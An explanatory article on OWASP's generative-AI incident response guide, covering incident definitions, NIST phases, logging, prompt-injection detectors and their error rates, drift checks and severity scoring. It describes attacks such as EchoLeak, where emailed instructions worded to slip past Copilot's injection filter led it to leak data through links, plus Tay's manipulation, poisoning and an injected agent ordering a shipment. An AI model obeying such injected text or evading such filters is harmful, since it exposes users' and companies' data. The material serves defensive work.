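# The OWASP GenAI Incident Response Guide: handling security incidents in generative AI systems

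## What is the guide, and how does it adapt NIST's incident-response life cycle?

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is a handbook of about 80 pages for teams that handle failures in generative AI systems, which produce text, images or code on request. Incident response means preparing for security incidents, detecting them, limiting the damage, removing the cause and learning from what happened. Security teams developed it for stolen passwords, malicious software and overloaded servers. Generative AI systems can also fail in other ways. For example, a chatbot can state a refund policy that doesn't exist, and an email assistant can follow a command that a stranger has hidden in a message.

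OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked lists of software security risks. Its GenAI Security Project keeps one such list for applications that run on large language models, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, numbered LLM01 to LLM10. The project's threat-intelligence initiative, now listed as *AI Threat Intelligence and Response*, convened a panel of experts to write the guide, which appeared on 28 July 2025 and names 22 contributors. The initiative also studies how well language models write attack code and has issued advice on deepfakes.

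The panel's members realised that they would probably be asked to fix generative AI applications when something went wrong, but they found little public guidance on how to do it. They also pointed to a 2025 McKinsey survey in which fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI. So they wrote the guide mainly for security practitioners, without assuming deep knowledge of the technology, and secondarily for security leaders and system architects. OWASP says the guide complements an organisation's existing processes and covers only what is specific to generative AI, so it does not include an ordinary response plan for teams that lack one.

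A user directs a language model with a prompt, and the same prompt can produce different answers because the output depends partly on chance. A fluent but false answer is called a hallucination. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application fetches documents from a store when the user asks a question, and the model uses them to answer. An agent pursues a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, email or code execution.

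Each addition opens a route for attackers. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it in directly or, in indirect prompt injection, plant it in a web page or document that the model will later read. Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from so that it picks up behaviour the attacker wants. If that behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present, the model has a backdoor. For technical detail, the panel refers readers to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

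### What counts as an AI incident

Ordinary cybersecurity has a fairly settled definition of an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition from a 2014 federal law. An incident is an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority". The definition also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies.

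AI had no equivalent when the guide came out. The panel said so, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise found no consensus definition as of that same month. There were serious candidates, though. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which Karine Perset and Luis Aranda wrote in 2024, starts from harm. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

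- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial loss counts as harm to property. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard", not an incident.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, uses a different definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. A near miss can therefore be an incident in the database and a hazard under the OECD's definitions. However, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022)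 explained that a risk must be realised in an event to qualify, and that a backlog of "issues" had built up because they did not meet this requirement.

The OWASP GenAI Incident Response Guide defines an AI incident as any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". This is broader than the existing definitions it reviews. The guide says it will show why the OECD's definition is the most useful, but it doesn't make that argument. It does note that the competing definitions cover potential as well as actual harm, which blurs the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards.

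Three of the guide's own cases show how much ground that covers.

Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a passenger about a bereavement-fare policy that did not exist. No attacker was involved, but the passenger lost money, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation.

In 2016, Microsoft released an experimental Twitter chatbot called Tay that learned from its conversations. Users bombarded it with extremist material, and within hours it was posting hateful messages. Microsoft shut it down within a day and apologised. The users had exploited a design that let the bot learn from unfiltered input, without breaking into Microsoft's servers.

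EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could send an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as though they were meant for the human recipient so that they would get past Microsoft's injection filter. The instructions led Copilot to put sensitive data into the address of a link, and the attacker could get that link past the remaining defences by exploiting link formatting, SharePoint and Teams. The victim did not have to click anything. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, but Microsoft patched it and no customers were compromised.

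Sorting these cases under the four definitions takes some judgement, but the differences are plain enough.

| Definition | Air Canada | Tay | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues (cybersecurity incident) | No: nobody endangered the airline's data or systems | Doubtful: abuse by users, but no breach | A vulnerability, until somebody exploits it |
| OECD | Incident (financial harm) | Incident (hate speech) | Hazard |
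| Atherton and McGregor | Incident | Incident | Probably an issue, not an incident |
| OWASP | Incident | Incident | Incident |

EchoLeak counts as an incident only because the definition includes the word "risk-elevating". That is a sensible choice for a response team, since a company that learned of the flaw in June 2025 had work to do whether or not anyone had stolen its data. The word "unintended" is harder to defend. Language models produce unintended outputs all the time, most of them harmless, and because only one of the three adjectives has to apply, each of those outputs is an incident on a literal reading. The definition sets out what a team may look at but gives little help in deciding what deserves a response, so the team has to decide that in the later steps for declaring and ranking incidents.

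OWASP lists seven ways AI incidents differ from ordinary ones, and several directly affect responders' work. The wording of prompts becomes evidence, alongside system logs and network traffic. Because a model's output is partly random, harm can occur without an attacker. Even a model's developers may be unable to explain a particular answer, which makes the root cause hard to find. Performance can also drift as changes in the world move a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy away from their baseline. These differences change what a team does within each step of a response much more than they change the order of the steps, so OWASP took the order from NIST.

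### Four phases, three kinds of attack

The order comes from NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Special Publication 800-61, Revision 2), by Cichonski, Millar and colleagues (2012), which divides incident response into four phases.

1. Preparation: the organisation trains a team, acquires tools and puts controls in place to keep the number of incidents down.
2. Detection and analysis: the team works out whether an incident has occurred and, if so, its type, extent and magnitude. For many organisations, in the authors' view, this is the hardest part.
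3. Containment, eradication and recovery: the team stops the spread, removes the cause and restores trustworthy service.
4. Post-incident activity: the organisation reports on the cause and cost, and draws lessons that feed back into preparation.

The phases overlap in practice. A team that is cleaning one infected machine may discover another and have to go back to detection.

The guide follows this scheme unevenly. About thirty pages of general material come first, under the broad heading of preparation. They cover an inventory of the models, datasets and software in use (often called an AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM) and the connection of AI logs to SIEM systems, which collect and correlate logs, and SOAR systems, which trigger automatic responses to alerts. They also cover reporting, severity and the "blast radius", which is everything an incident has affected, including decisions people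 based on wrong outputs.

The guide then covers the remaining phases three times in about twenty pages, once each for attacks on AI systems, supply chains and third-party model providers. It repeats them because what a team can do depends on who controls the compromised part. If the problem lies with an outside provider, the team cannot clean the provider's servers, but it can cut the connection and recheck the answers it received while the provider was compromised.

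All three chapters cover attacks, although the panel's definition of an AI incident is broader. The Air Canada case, the first in the guide, clearly meets that definition but fits none of the three chapters. A team whose chatbot hallucinates without an attacker involved can use the general chapters but must adapt the rest.

### The newer NIST model

NIST (2025) announced on 3 April that Revision 3 superseded Revision 2, nearly four months before OWASP published the guide. Nelson and colleagues had already released a draft of Revision 3 a year earlier. The guide's reference list still cites Revision 2, the 2012 text, twice and omits Revision 3.

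Nelson and colleagues say they gave up the old cycle because incidents have changed. In 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two, so it made sense to treat response as a separate activity with a beginning and an end. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery can take weeks or months. Revision 3 therefore spreads the work over the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Three functions support response without being part of it: Govern (strategy and policy), Identify (understanding current risks) and Protect (safeguards). The other three, Detect, Respond and Recover, make up the response itself. A category called Improvement, formally part of Identify, collects lessons from every function at any time and feeds them back to all six.

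The document includes its own conversion from the old phases to the new functions, and the guide's chapters can be set beside it.

| Phase in Revision 2 | Functions in Revision 3 | Place in the OWASP guide |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | General chapters |
| Detection and analysis | Detect; Identify (Improvement) | General chapters, then once for each kind of attack |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover; Identify (Improvement) | Once for each kind of attack |
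| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) | Once for each kind of attack |

The mismatch matters very little to a team in the middle of an incident, because people still have to notice a problem before they can contain it, and contain it before they can restore service. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to use whichever life cycle suits them best. They also deliberately left most of the practical detail out of Revision 3, because methods change too often and differ too much between technologies to keep current in one fixed publication. A specialised handbook can supply that detail, and the old phases are a reasonable way to organise it.

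Organisations that plan, audit or report by the six functions have extra work to do. They have to divide the guide's preparation material among three functions, with the naming of risk owners under Govern, the model inventory under Identify and access restrictions under Protect. They also have to separate Respond from Recover in each attack chapter. Most of this is clerical. A more substantial difference is that the guide puts lessons learned at the end of each attack chapter, following Revision 2, whereas Revision 3 calls for sharing many of them as soon as somebody identifies them. The newer advice seems clearly better for prompt injection, since a malicious text that worked on one of a company's assistants may work on its others the same day.

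### Two later frameworks

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, has already done some of the translation. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (October 2025) begins with a table that assigns AI tasks to each function of Revision 3. Under Govern, an organisation decides who may deploy new model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Under Identify, it keeps inventories of datasets, models and prompts, and under Protect, it encrypts saved models and limits access to them. Under Detect, it ensures adequate monitoring. Its tasks under Respond include replacing the model with a safe earlier copy and revoking leaked keys. Under Recover, it rebuilds or retrains from a trusted baseline and tests the result before full release. Under Improvement, it uses material from the incident in later training and updates its monitoring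 tools.

An OWASP reader who must report by function could use this table as a crosswalk. Its use is limited, though, because the Coalition for Secure AI goes back to NIST's four phases from 2012 in its detailed workflow a few pages later.

Like the OWASP guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (January 2026) uses NIST's older four-phase life cycle. It credits the four phases to Revision 3, although Revision 3 presents them as the previous model.

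The Japanese book has a different purpose from the guide. The Japan AI Safety Institute states in the summary edition that the book offers no list of best practices, and the book concentrates on the two middle phases. It considers an AI system's observability (how far people can see what the system is doing and why) and controllability (how finely they can stop or change it). A company that has control but no visibility can halt its system without finding the cause, and so tends to shut down far too much, while a company that has only visibility cannot intervene. In one invented scenario, a planning agent reads an outside report that contains an indirect prompt injection and orders an unauthorised shipment in the middle of the night. The developer insists that the model is normal, the provider reports an unexpected command, and the company, which has too little information to settle the matter,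 goes back to running the process by hand.

The book also defines an AI incident more narrowly than the guide does. The Japan AI Safety Institute counts a system's behaviour as an incident only if it departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what the organisation or society will tolerate. This adds the threshold that OWASP's wording lacks, provided the organisation has decided in advance what it will tolerate. A team can also use the two questions before an incident to check whether it could carry out the guide's steps. For example, a team that can only turn off the whole assistant cannot follow an instruction to isolate one contaminated document store.

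## What should be ready beforehand, and how is an incident noticed?

Suppose an employee reports that the company's AI assistant has started recommending a supplier nobody has heard of. A responder has to find out which model produced the answer, which documents it drew on, what else uses those documents and who has the authority to switch the assistant off. Much of OWASP's preparation advice is about recording these facts in advance, because looking for them during an incident wastes time.

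### Inventory, model cards and risk register

Preparation starts with an inventory of every component of the company's AI systems. OWASP's list includes models from outside suppliers, models the company has adapted, training data, the document stores behind RAG, agents, plugins and guardrails (the filters and rules that restrict what a model may receive or produce). Compiling the inventory takes some investigation, because ordinary software can contain unlabelled AI functions. In the supplier example, responders could use the inventory to find which other assistants read the same document store and might be giving the same advice. If it also records how important each system is and how sensitive its data are, they know which to check first.

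The inventory should also cover service accounts, the identities programs use to log in to other programs. An agent that reads email and updates customer records does so through these accounts. If an attacker takes control of the agent, the responder needs to know what its accounts can reach and which keys to revoke. OWASP advises paying special attention to these accounts but covers them in only one paragraph and doesn't list what to record.

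A model card lists a single model's purpose, origin, versions, test results and known failures. It should also include a checksum, a short code computed from the contents of the model file. Any change to the file changes the code, so a responder can recompute it to quickly tell whether somebody has altered or replaced the model. A matching checksum shows only that the file is the one the company recorded, so it won't reveal whether an attacker had already poisoned the training data. A company that rents its model from a provider has no file to check and must rely on the rest of the card, especially the known failures, which help a responder tell a new problem from an old weakness.

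Many companies already keep a risk register that rates each risk by impact and likelihood. OWASP adds velocity, which is how fast the harm arrives once something sets it off. Its example is a hallucinated financial statement that attracts immediate media attention. A sample entry rates a prompt injection that leaks sensitive data as high in impact, medium in likelihood and high in velocity. There is no formula for combining the three ratings, but velocity is useful on its own because if the harm will arrive before anyone can read an alert, the company has to decide beforehand what its software may do without human approval. The guide calls for clear risk owners, but the sample entry names two, the chief information security officer and the chief AI officer.

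### Owners, teams and training

Every critical AI system needs a named owner who can help repair it. OWASP suggests a chart showing who does each task, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. A contact list should give two phone numbers and a backup for each person, and include outsiders such as the model provider, the cloud host and regulators.

The recommended response team depends on the size of the organisation.

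| Organisation | Team | Working arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 200 employees, up to two data products) | 5 to 7 people | Staff combine roles; outside lawyers advise part-time; an outside monitoring service provides round-the-clock cover |
| Medium (200 to 2,000 employees, several AI services) | 8 to 15 people | A machine-learning engineer and a data scientist take weekly turns on call; the team holds exercises every quarter |
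| Large (over 2,000 employees, or a regulated sector) | Several sub-teams, no headcount given | Separate groups handle test attacks, model governance and threat intelligence; regional managers hand over between time zones |

OWASP's main list has nine AI-specific roles. An AI security specialist interprets attacks on models, and a prompt-injection analyst reproduces the malicious prompts. A machine-learning engineer traces faults through the data and training, while a data scientist measures how much the model's behaviour has changed. Another person secures the machine-learning infrastructure. The model governance lead checks versions and documentation and decides whether to restore an earlier model or shut the system down. A red-team lead attacks the repaired system to test the fix. An ethics and risk adviser considers the wider harm, and the product owner explains what the business could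 lose.

These are in addition to ten conventional roles, such as forensic analyst and network engineer, so a small firm's five to seven people would have to cover 19 roles, or roughly three to four each.

A team of that size seems manageable for a firm of 150 people that builds its own AI product. It is much less realistic for a firm of 20, where it would take up a quarter to a third of the staff. A firm that only rents a chatbot may have no machine-learning engineer or data scientist to appoint. OWASP cites no evidence for its team sizes, but it allows roles to overlap, accepts outside advisers and suggests calling in specialists only when an incident needs them. A very small firm could reasonably settle for two people who can each switch off the application and revoke its keys, with a lawyer and the model provider on call. It would need outsiders to investigate a damaged model.

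Training should teach responders how models work, where the logs are and what evidence to save. For example, a system that keeps learning from its users will continue to change after an incident, so the team needs to save a copy before it does. In a tabletop exercise, the team talks through an invented incident step by step. This inexpensive exercise can expose a missing phone number or a shutdown switch that nobody present has permission to use. Other employees should learn to recognise a malfunctioning system and know where to report it. OWASP also wants them to understand that not every successful prompt injection needs reporting.

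### Logging and its privacy cost

Detection begins with logs, and OWASP recommends sending prompts, outputs, training jobs, data-pipeline events and processor use to the same place as the company's other security records. In a RAG system, the log should also show which documents the application retrieved and which model version produced the answer. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a responder may be unable to reproduce an answer that wasn't logged.

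However, users type confidential information into prompts. OWASP acknowledges that storing prompts may raise privacy concerns but doesn't discuss them further. It also makes the problem worse by recommending unalterable audit trails, full prompt histories and alerts that include user details. An unalterable record can conflict with a person's request to have their personal data deleted. The log also holds many people's secrets in one place, which makes it worth stealing.

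A company could apply OWASP's advice on datasets to its prompt log by documenting who has access, what it has anonymised and when it deletes the data. It might remove names and account numbers, restrict access to a few responders, and delete routine prompts after a fixed period while keeping those connected with an incident. However, OWASP also suggests running new detection rules over old logs to find attacks that earlier rules missed, which a company can't do with prompts it has deleted.

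### Screening prompts

OWASP describes a sequence of checks on prompts, starting with keyword rules, which need the least computing power and look for known phrases and patterns. Suspicious prompts then go through a semantic check, which converts text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and can therefore recognise a known attack in new words. A language model can also assess a prompt's intent, and the riskiest cases go to a person.

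OWASP reports no error rates for any of these checks, but two 2026 evaluations give some idea of them. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a simple set of keyword and pattern rules as a baseline. In the main test, the rules raised no false alarms but caught only 3.5% of the attacks. They also raised false alarms on 23% of harmless prompts that discussed security.

An attack that passes the keyword stage never reaches the semantic check. With these rules, that would have happened to more than 96% of the attacks. A company could write better rules, but the sequence would still have this weakness. It seems wiser to run the semantic check on every prompt and on all outside content an agent reads, and to accept the extra cost and delay.

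Trained detectors catch far more attacks but also block harmless prompts. The best one that Shire and Kim trained scored 0.988 on a scale where 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms, but it blocked about 31% of the harmless security-related prompts they took from public collections. They chose difficult prompts, so the 31% is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate among ordinary users, but a security team that uses an AI assistant writes prompts like these every day.

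Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on harmless and tampered tool results, the text that an agent receives from tools such as calendars and databases. False-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. In one test, two detectors flagged about 30% of the harmless results. Because a single flagged result is enough to stop a task, this would have blocked 60 to 69% of the agent's tasks.

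A detector's score on one test was also a poor guide to its score on another. With false alarms held at 1%, one detector caught 95% of the attacks in a test that resembled its training data and only 2% in another. The best detector, which its makers had trained on the kind of text agents read, caught 82% and 100% of the attacks in the two agent tests. Liu also tried two small general-purpose language models as judges, and they caught between 54% and 78%. Using a language model as a judge therefore doesn't guarantee better results than a cheaper specialised detector.

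All these attacks came from public collections, and Liu expects an attacker who adapts to a particular detector to succeed more often. Liu advises measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool results before choosing a detector. This is more useful than anything OWASP says about choosing one, and a small firm can do it with a sample of its own logs.

Attacks are usually rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tool results a day, and ten of them contain an attack. A detector that catches 82% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results would raise about 1,000 false alarms and eight real ones. A small team can't read that many alerts, so it has to combine them with other signals and let software handle some of them.

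### Patterns over time and automatic actions

Some attacks are easier to recognise from a series of prompts than from a single one. OWASP recommends watching for users who send prompts unusually fast, reword a blocked request little by little, or send similar text from several accounts. It also suggests storing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each malicious prompt to detect variations. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single character changes, so it would find only exact copies. A semantic check, which compares meaning, is better for detecting variations.

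OWASP gives five example rules, each with an action that the software takes automatically.

| Signal | Suspected problem | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 failed content checks from one internet address in 10 minutes | Prompt injection | Suspend the access key and notify the person on call |
| Output that matches the pattern of a password or key | Disclosure of sensitive information | Block the response and replace the credentials |
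| A large model file leaving the network | Model theft | Stop outgoing traffic and open an incident ticket |
| A rarely used plugin called after a prompt that resembles code | Plugin abuse | Make the user log in again and log the session |
| Abnormal processor use together with unusual outgoing traffic | Excessive use of resources | Isolate the system, stop the process, block suspicious connections and open a ticket |

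The first rule's reliability depends on the content check behind it. If the check wrongly fails 1% of harmless requests, an internet address would have to send about 5,000 of them in ten minutes to trigger the rule. If it wrongly fails 30%, about 170 would be enough, and a busy office sharing one address could send that many. The software would then suspend a key that the whole office might depend on. A company can check for false alarms safely by running a rule for a few weeks with its action switched off and counting how often it would have fired.

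The same rule would miss an attack that works the first time, such as the single email in the EchoLeak case. None of the five would have caught the fare policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, because it contained no secrets and didn't strain the servers. To catch that kind of error, somebody has to compare answers with the company's policies or take customer complaints seriously.

OWASP also recommends alerts that combine signals, such as a 20% fall in the model's confidence while unusual inputs triple. Every alert should link to written instructions that name the person on call and set out the first hour's work. How much of this a company can do depends on which of four maturity levels it has reached:

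1. *Ad hoc*: logs are scattered, and the company learns of incidents from user complaints.
2. *Systematic*: AI logs reach the central security system, the first AI-specific rules are in place, and staff check for drift every week.
3. *Integrated*: software looks for anomalies in real time, and test attacks show whether detection has gaps.
4. *AI-empowered*: AI groups the alerts and proposes new rules, and the team searches for unfamiliar threats before an alarm sounds.

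OWASP associates the third level with mission-critical AI. A small firm with one customer chatbot could sensibly stop at the second.

### A worked drift calculation

For a weekly drift check, the team needs a way to put a number on change. One of the measures OWASP names is the Population Stability Index, for which it gives neither a formula nor a threshold. The index compares the current share of results in each category, *a*, with the baseline share, *e*:

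PSI = sum over all categories of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the shares move apart.

In this invented example, a company sends its assistant the same test prompts every week and counts the answers, refusals and errors.

| Outcome | Baseline (*e*) | Current (*a*) | (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
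| Answered | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.0575 |
| Refused | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.1040 |
| Failed | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0347 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1962 |

The index is about 0.20, and whether that is a large change depends on which rule of thumb the company uses. Banks apply the index to models that score borrowers, and *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule that treats 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything higher as substantial. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper boundary at 0.2. If one more prompt in every hundred moved from answered to refused, the index would rise to about 0.21, which is significant on the medical scale but still small on the banking one.

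The number of test prompts also matters. With several hundred, chance alone would almost never produce an index of 0.20. With only 20, and a 5% chance of failure on each, more than a third of the weekly runs would have no failures. The formula wouldn't work for those runs because, as du Pisanie and colleagues note, the index becomes infinite when a category is present in one sample and absent from the other.

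Even a reliable figure does not show the cause. Refusals and errors could rise because an attacker planted documents that confuse the assistant, or because the provider released a more cautious model that declines borderline requests and formats some answers in a way the company's software can't read. If both causes changed the shares in the same way, the index would be the same.

Ordinary updates have such effects. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several versions of Anthropic's Claude on the same programming tasks. Some versions returned an empty result for security reasons on tasks that an older one had completed, and others changed the output format or the type of error. One model's code passed every test on one day and failed a safety test the next, which may point to an unannounced change at the provider.

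A serious change can also leave the index the same. If the assistant starts answering refund questions wrongly, the shares don't change, because it is still answering them. They also don't change if it starts refusing ten prompts it used to answer and answering ten it used to refuse. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, addresses the second problem by counting the requests whose type of outcome differs between two versions. That count doesn't detect wrong answers either, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately. A small firm could do both with a spreadsheet and a few dozen questions whose right answers it knows.

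It helps to know when a provider has changed something, but providers don't always say so. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that such changes take from a day to several weeks to detect, because they don't raise the error rates that companies usually monitor. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a cheaper way to look for them. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a single letter to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words or word fragments. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those said it made changes regularly.

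Chauvin and colleagues estimate that the method costs about 14 cents a year for each service. It works only where the provider reveals those probabilities, which 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway did. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. But if it detects a change on the same day that the drift index jumps, the responder has good reason to call the provider before searching for an attacker.

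## How does a team decide what kind of incident it has, and how serious it is?

When an alert fires, the responder usually doesn't know whether an attacker has tampered with the AI or broken into the server it runs on, or whether there is an attacker at all. To help responders start sorting this out, OWASP divides an AI system into four layers and lists signs of trouble for each.

### The four layers

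| Layer | What it covers | A sign of AI compromise | A sign of ordinary cyber compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training data, learned parameters and behaviour | The model goes wrong whenever a particular trigger appears in the input | Model files are missing or corrupted after unauthorised access |
| Implementation | The code, pipelines and interfaces that build and serve the model | A sudden surge of queries that seem designed to reconstruct the model | Somebody uses an access key without permission |
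| System | Storage, file systems and processors | Processors run hard with no legitimate job to explain it | Cryptocurrency-mining software on the AI servers |
| Runtime | Live inputs and outputs | The assistant unexpectedly reveals confidential information | An intruder runs their own code where the model operates |

The last two columns can describe the same event. Mining software, for instance, would make the processors run hard. In the model layer, OWASP lists a checksum mismatch under both headings. An attacker with a stolen password may have replaced the model with a backdoored copy, which would be both a cyber compromise and an AI compromise. Or an engineer may have installed an update and forgotten to record the new checksum. The layers show where to start looking, but to find the cause, the responder has to check who changed the file and when, and then test how the model behaves.

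Both headings also assume a compromise, so they leave out faults that no attacker caused. A model that behaves differently after retraining may have learned from poisoned data or from a badly prepared batch. *Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw's slide deck from Google's Trust & Safety team, defines cybersecurity incidents as those that concern the system's security and AI incidents as those that concern the model's output and logic. Under these definitions, a hallucination is an AI incident whether or not an attacker caused it.

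In the earlier example of the assistant that recommends an unknown supplier, the model's checksum matches the one the company recorded, so nobody has swapped the file since then. The logs show that the odd recommendation appears only when the assistant retrieves a particular document, which points to the runtime layer. The storage records then show that an employee's account added the document at three in the morning, from a country where the company has no staff. The team now has to remove a prompt injection and close a stolen account. It would have missed the stolen account if it had stopped investigating at the runtime layer.

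### Matching layers to known risks

A reference table in the guide links each layer to entries in the 2025 OWASP Top 10, techniques in MITRE ATLAS and the relevant attack chapters. A responder who suspects a problem in the runtime layer can use the table to find likely risks and look up how each attack works. The table gives ATLAS techniques only by number, so anyone who doesn't know the catalogue will need to consult it. The runtime row also repeats two of the techniques three times.

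OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the Top 10 in August 2026, which changed eight of the ten numbers. The new numbers below come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, and the layers come from the guide.

| Risk | 2025 number | 2026 number | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | Runtime |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 | System, runtime |
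| Supply chain | LLM03 | LLM04 | Model, implementation, system |
| Data and model poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | Model, implementation |
| Improper output handling | LLM05 | LLM10 | Implementation, runtime |
| Excessive agency | LLM06 | LLM03 | Implementation, system |
| System prompt leakage (now hidden context exposure) | LLM07 | LLM08 | Runtime |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM08 | LLM09 | Model, implementation, runtime |
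| Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM07 | Model, runtime |
| Unbounded consumption | LLM10 | LLM06 | System, runtime |

Only two risks belong to a single layer, so knowing the risk rarely tells a responder which layer to investigate.

The renumbering can mislead readers of the guide, which labels the Air Canada case LLM06. In 2025 that number meant excessive agency, which is giving an AI system more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an assistant that only needs to read email but has a plugin that can also send it, so a malicious message could make the assistant forward private information to an attacker. In the 2026 list, excessive agency is LLM03, and LLM06 is unbounded consumption, in which uncontrolled use runs up costs or overloads the service. Companies that use these numbers in alert rules and incident tickets should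 include the year, as in "LLM06:2025".

The new edition is also the first to check practitioners' opinions against incident records. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, or 86%. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the records for the remaining quarter.

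Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten if the ranking had used only the records. OWASP's explanation, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but an attack on a company's private assistant might never be recorded publicly, regardless of how good its defences were. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the records. That makes the guide's lack of a chapter on hallucinations more serious.

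### Declaring an incident and scoring it

Before declaring an incident, a team considers how important the affected system is, whether it still works properly, and whether the cause looks like an attack or a malfunction. It also considers the state of the data, the effects on other operations, the possible harm, and any consequences for outside parties or regulators. OWASP sets no threshold for these factors, so two teams with the same facts could reach different decisions. A company could set its own threshold, for example by declaring an incident whenever any severity score described below is 2 or higher.

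The severity method gives an incident up to five scores, labelled A to E, each from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). OWASP names functional impact and data impact in its worked example. *GenAI Incident Severity Matrix* (2025), an article by the HackerNoon writer kpr, describes a matrix with the same labels, scores and example, and lists all five dimensions:

- AI functionality;
- data integrity;
- operational availability;
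- reputation;
- remediation effort.

The highest score decides the result:

Severity = max(A, B, C, D, E)

Suppose an attacker uses the supplier assistant to copy confidential contracts. The assistant still works for most purposes, so functionality scores 2. Losing the contracts is as serious as a data incident can be for this company, so data scores 4. Service never stops (1), few outsiders know (2), and the team can fix the problem by deleting one document and revoking one key (1). The team treats the incident as critical because the highest score is 4, even though the average is 2, which would make it medium.

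The rule stops mild scores from hiding a severe one. With an average, a company could make a data theft look less serious by adding dimensions that the theft didn't affect.

However, the rule gives the contract theft, which has a single extreme score of 4, the same rating as an incident that scores 4 on all five measures, with the assistant unusable, the data stolen, the service down, reporters calling and no prospect of repair. A team facing both at once needs another way to decide which to handle first. The simplest is to count the 4s.

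The rule also pushes ratings upwards. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of five scores from 1 to 4, 781 are critical, 211 high, 31 medium and only one low. Real incidents won't be spread evenly over these combinations, but one mistaken 4 is enough to get a minor incident rated critical. If an assessor wrongly gives a 4 one time in twenty on each dimension, independently, this will happen to about 23% of minor incidents. It would be sensible for a second person to confirm any critical rating that rests on a single score, as long as containment doesn't wait for them.

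None of the five dimensions explicitly covers injury or financial loss to people outside the company. OWASP asks teams about physical and financial harm before they declare an incident, but they then have to score it under a dimension such as functionality or reputation. OWASP allows companies to modify the matrix, and a sixth score for harm to people seems worth adding for a medical or financial assistant.

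### How far the damage has spread

In an ordinary intrusion, the blast radius might be a list of infected computers. For an AI incident, OWASP also includes the affected model versions and datasets, applications that use the model's outputs, other AI systems further along the chain, and financial and reputational exposure. It also includes decisions that people or software have already made based on wrong outputs, such as approving a fraudulent payment or misdiagnosing a patient.

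These decisions are easy to miss because repairing the AI doesn't reverse them. In an invented continuation of the supplier case, the attacker plants the document on Monday and the team deletes it on Thursday. The team finds in the logs that the assistant used the document in 240 answers, and that staff then placed 12 orders and paid two invoices. Deleting the document fixes later answers but doesn't cancel the orders or recover the money, so somebody also has to call the purchasing department and the bank.

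The damage can also re-enter the company's data. If a forecasting model learns from purchase records, it will treat the false supplier as an established one. OWASP recommends tracing such connections with the asset inventory and the network and workflow diagrams. If the company hadn't logged which documents the assistant retrieved, it would have to review every supplier recommendation since Monday, and it might not know to start from Monday.

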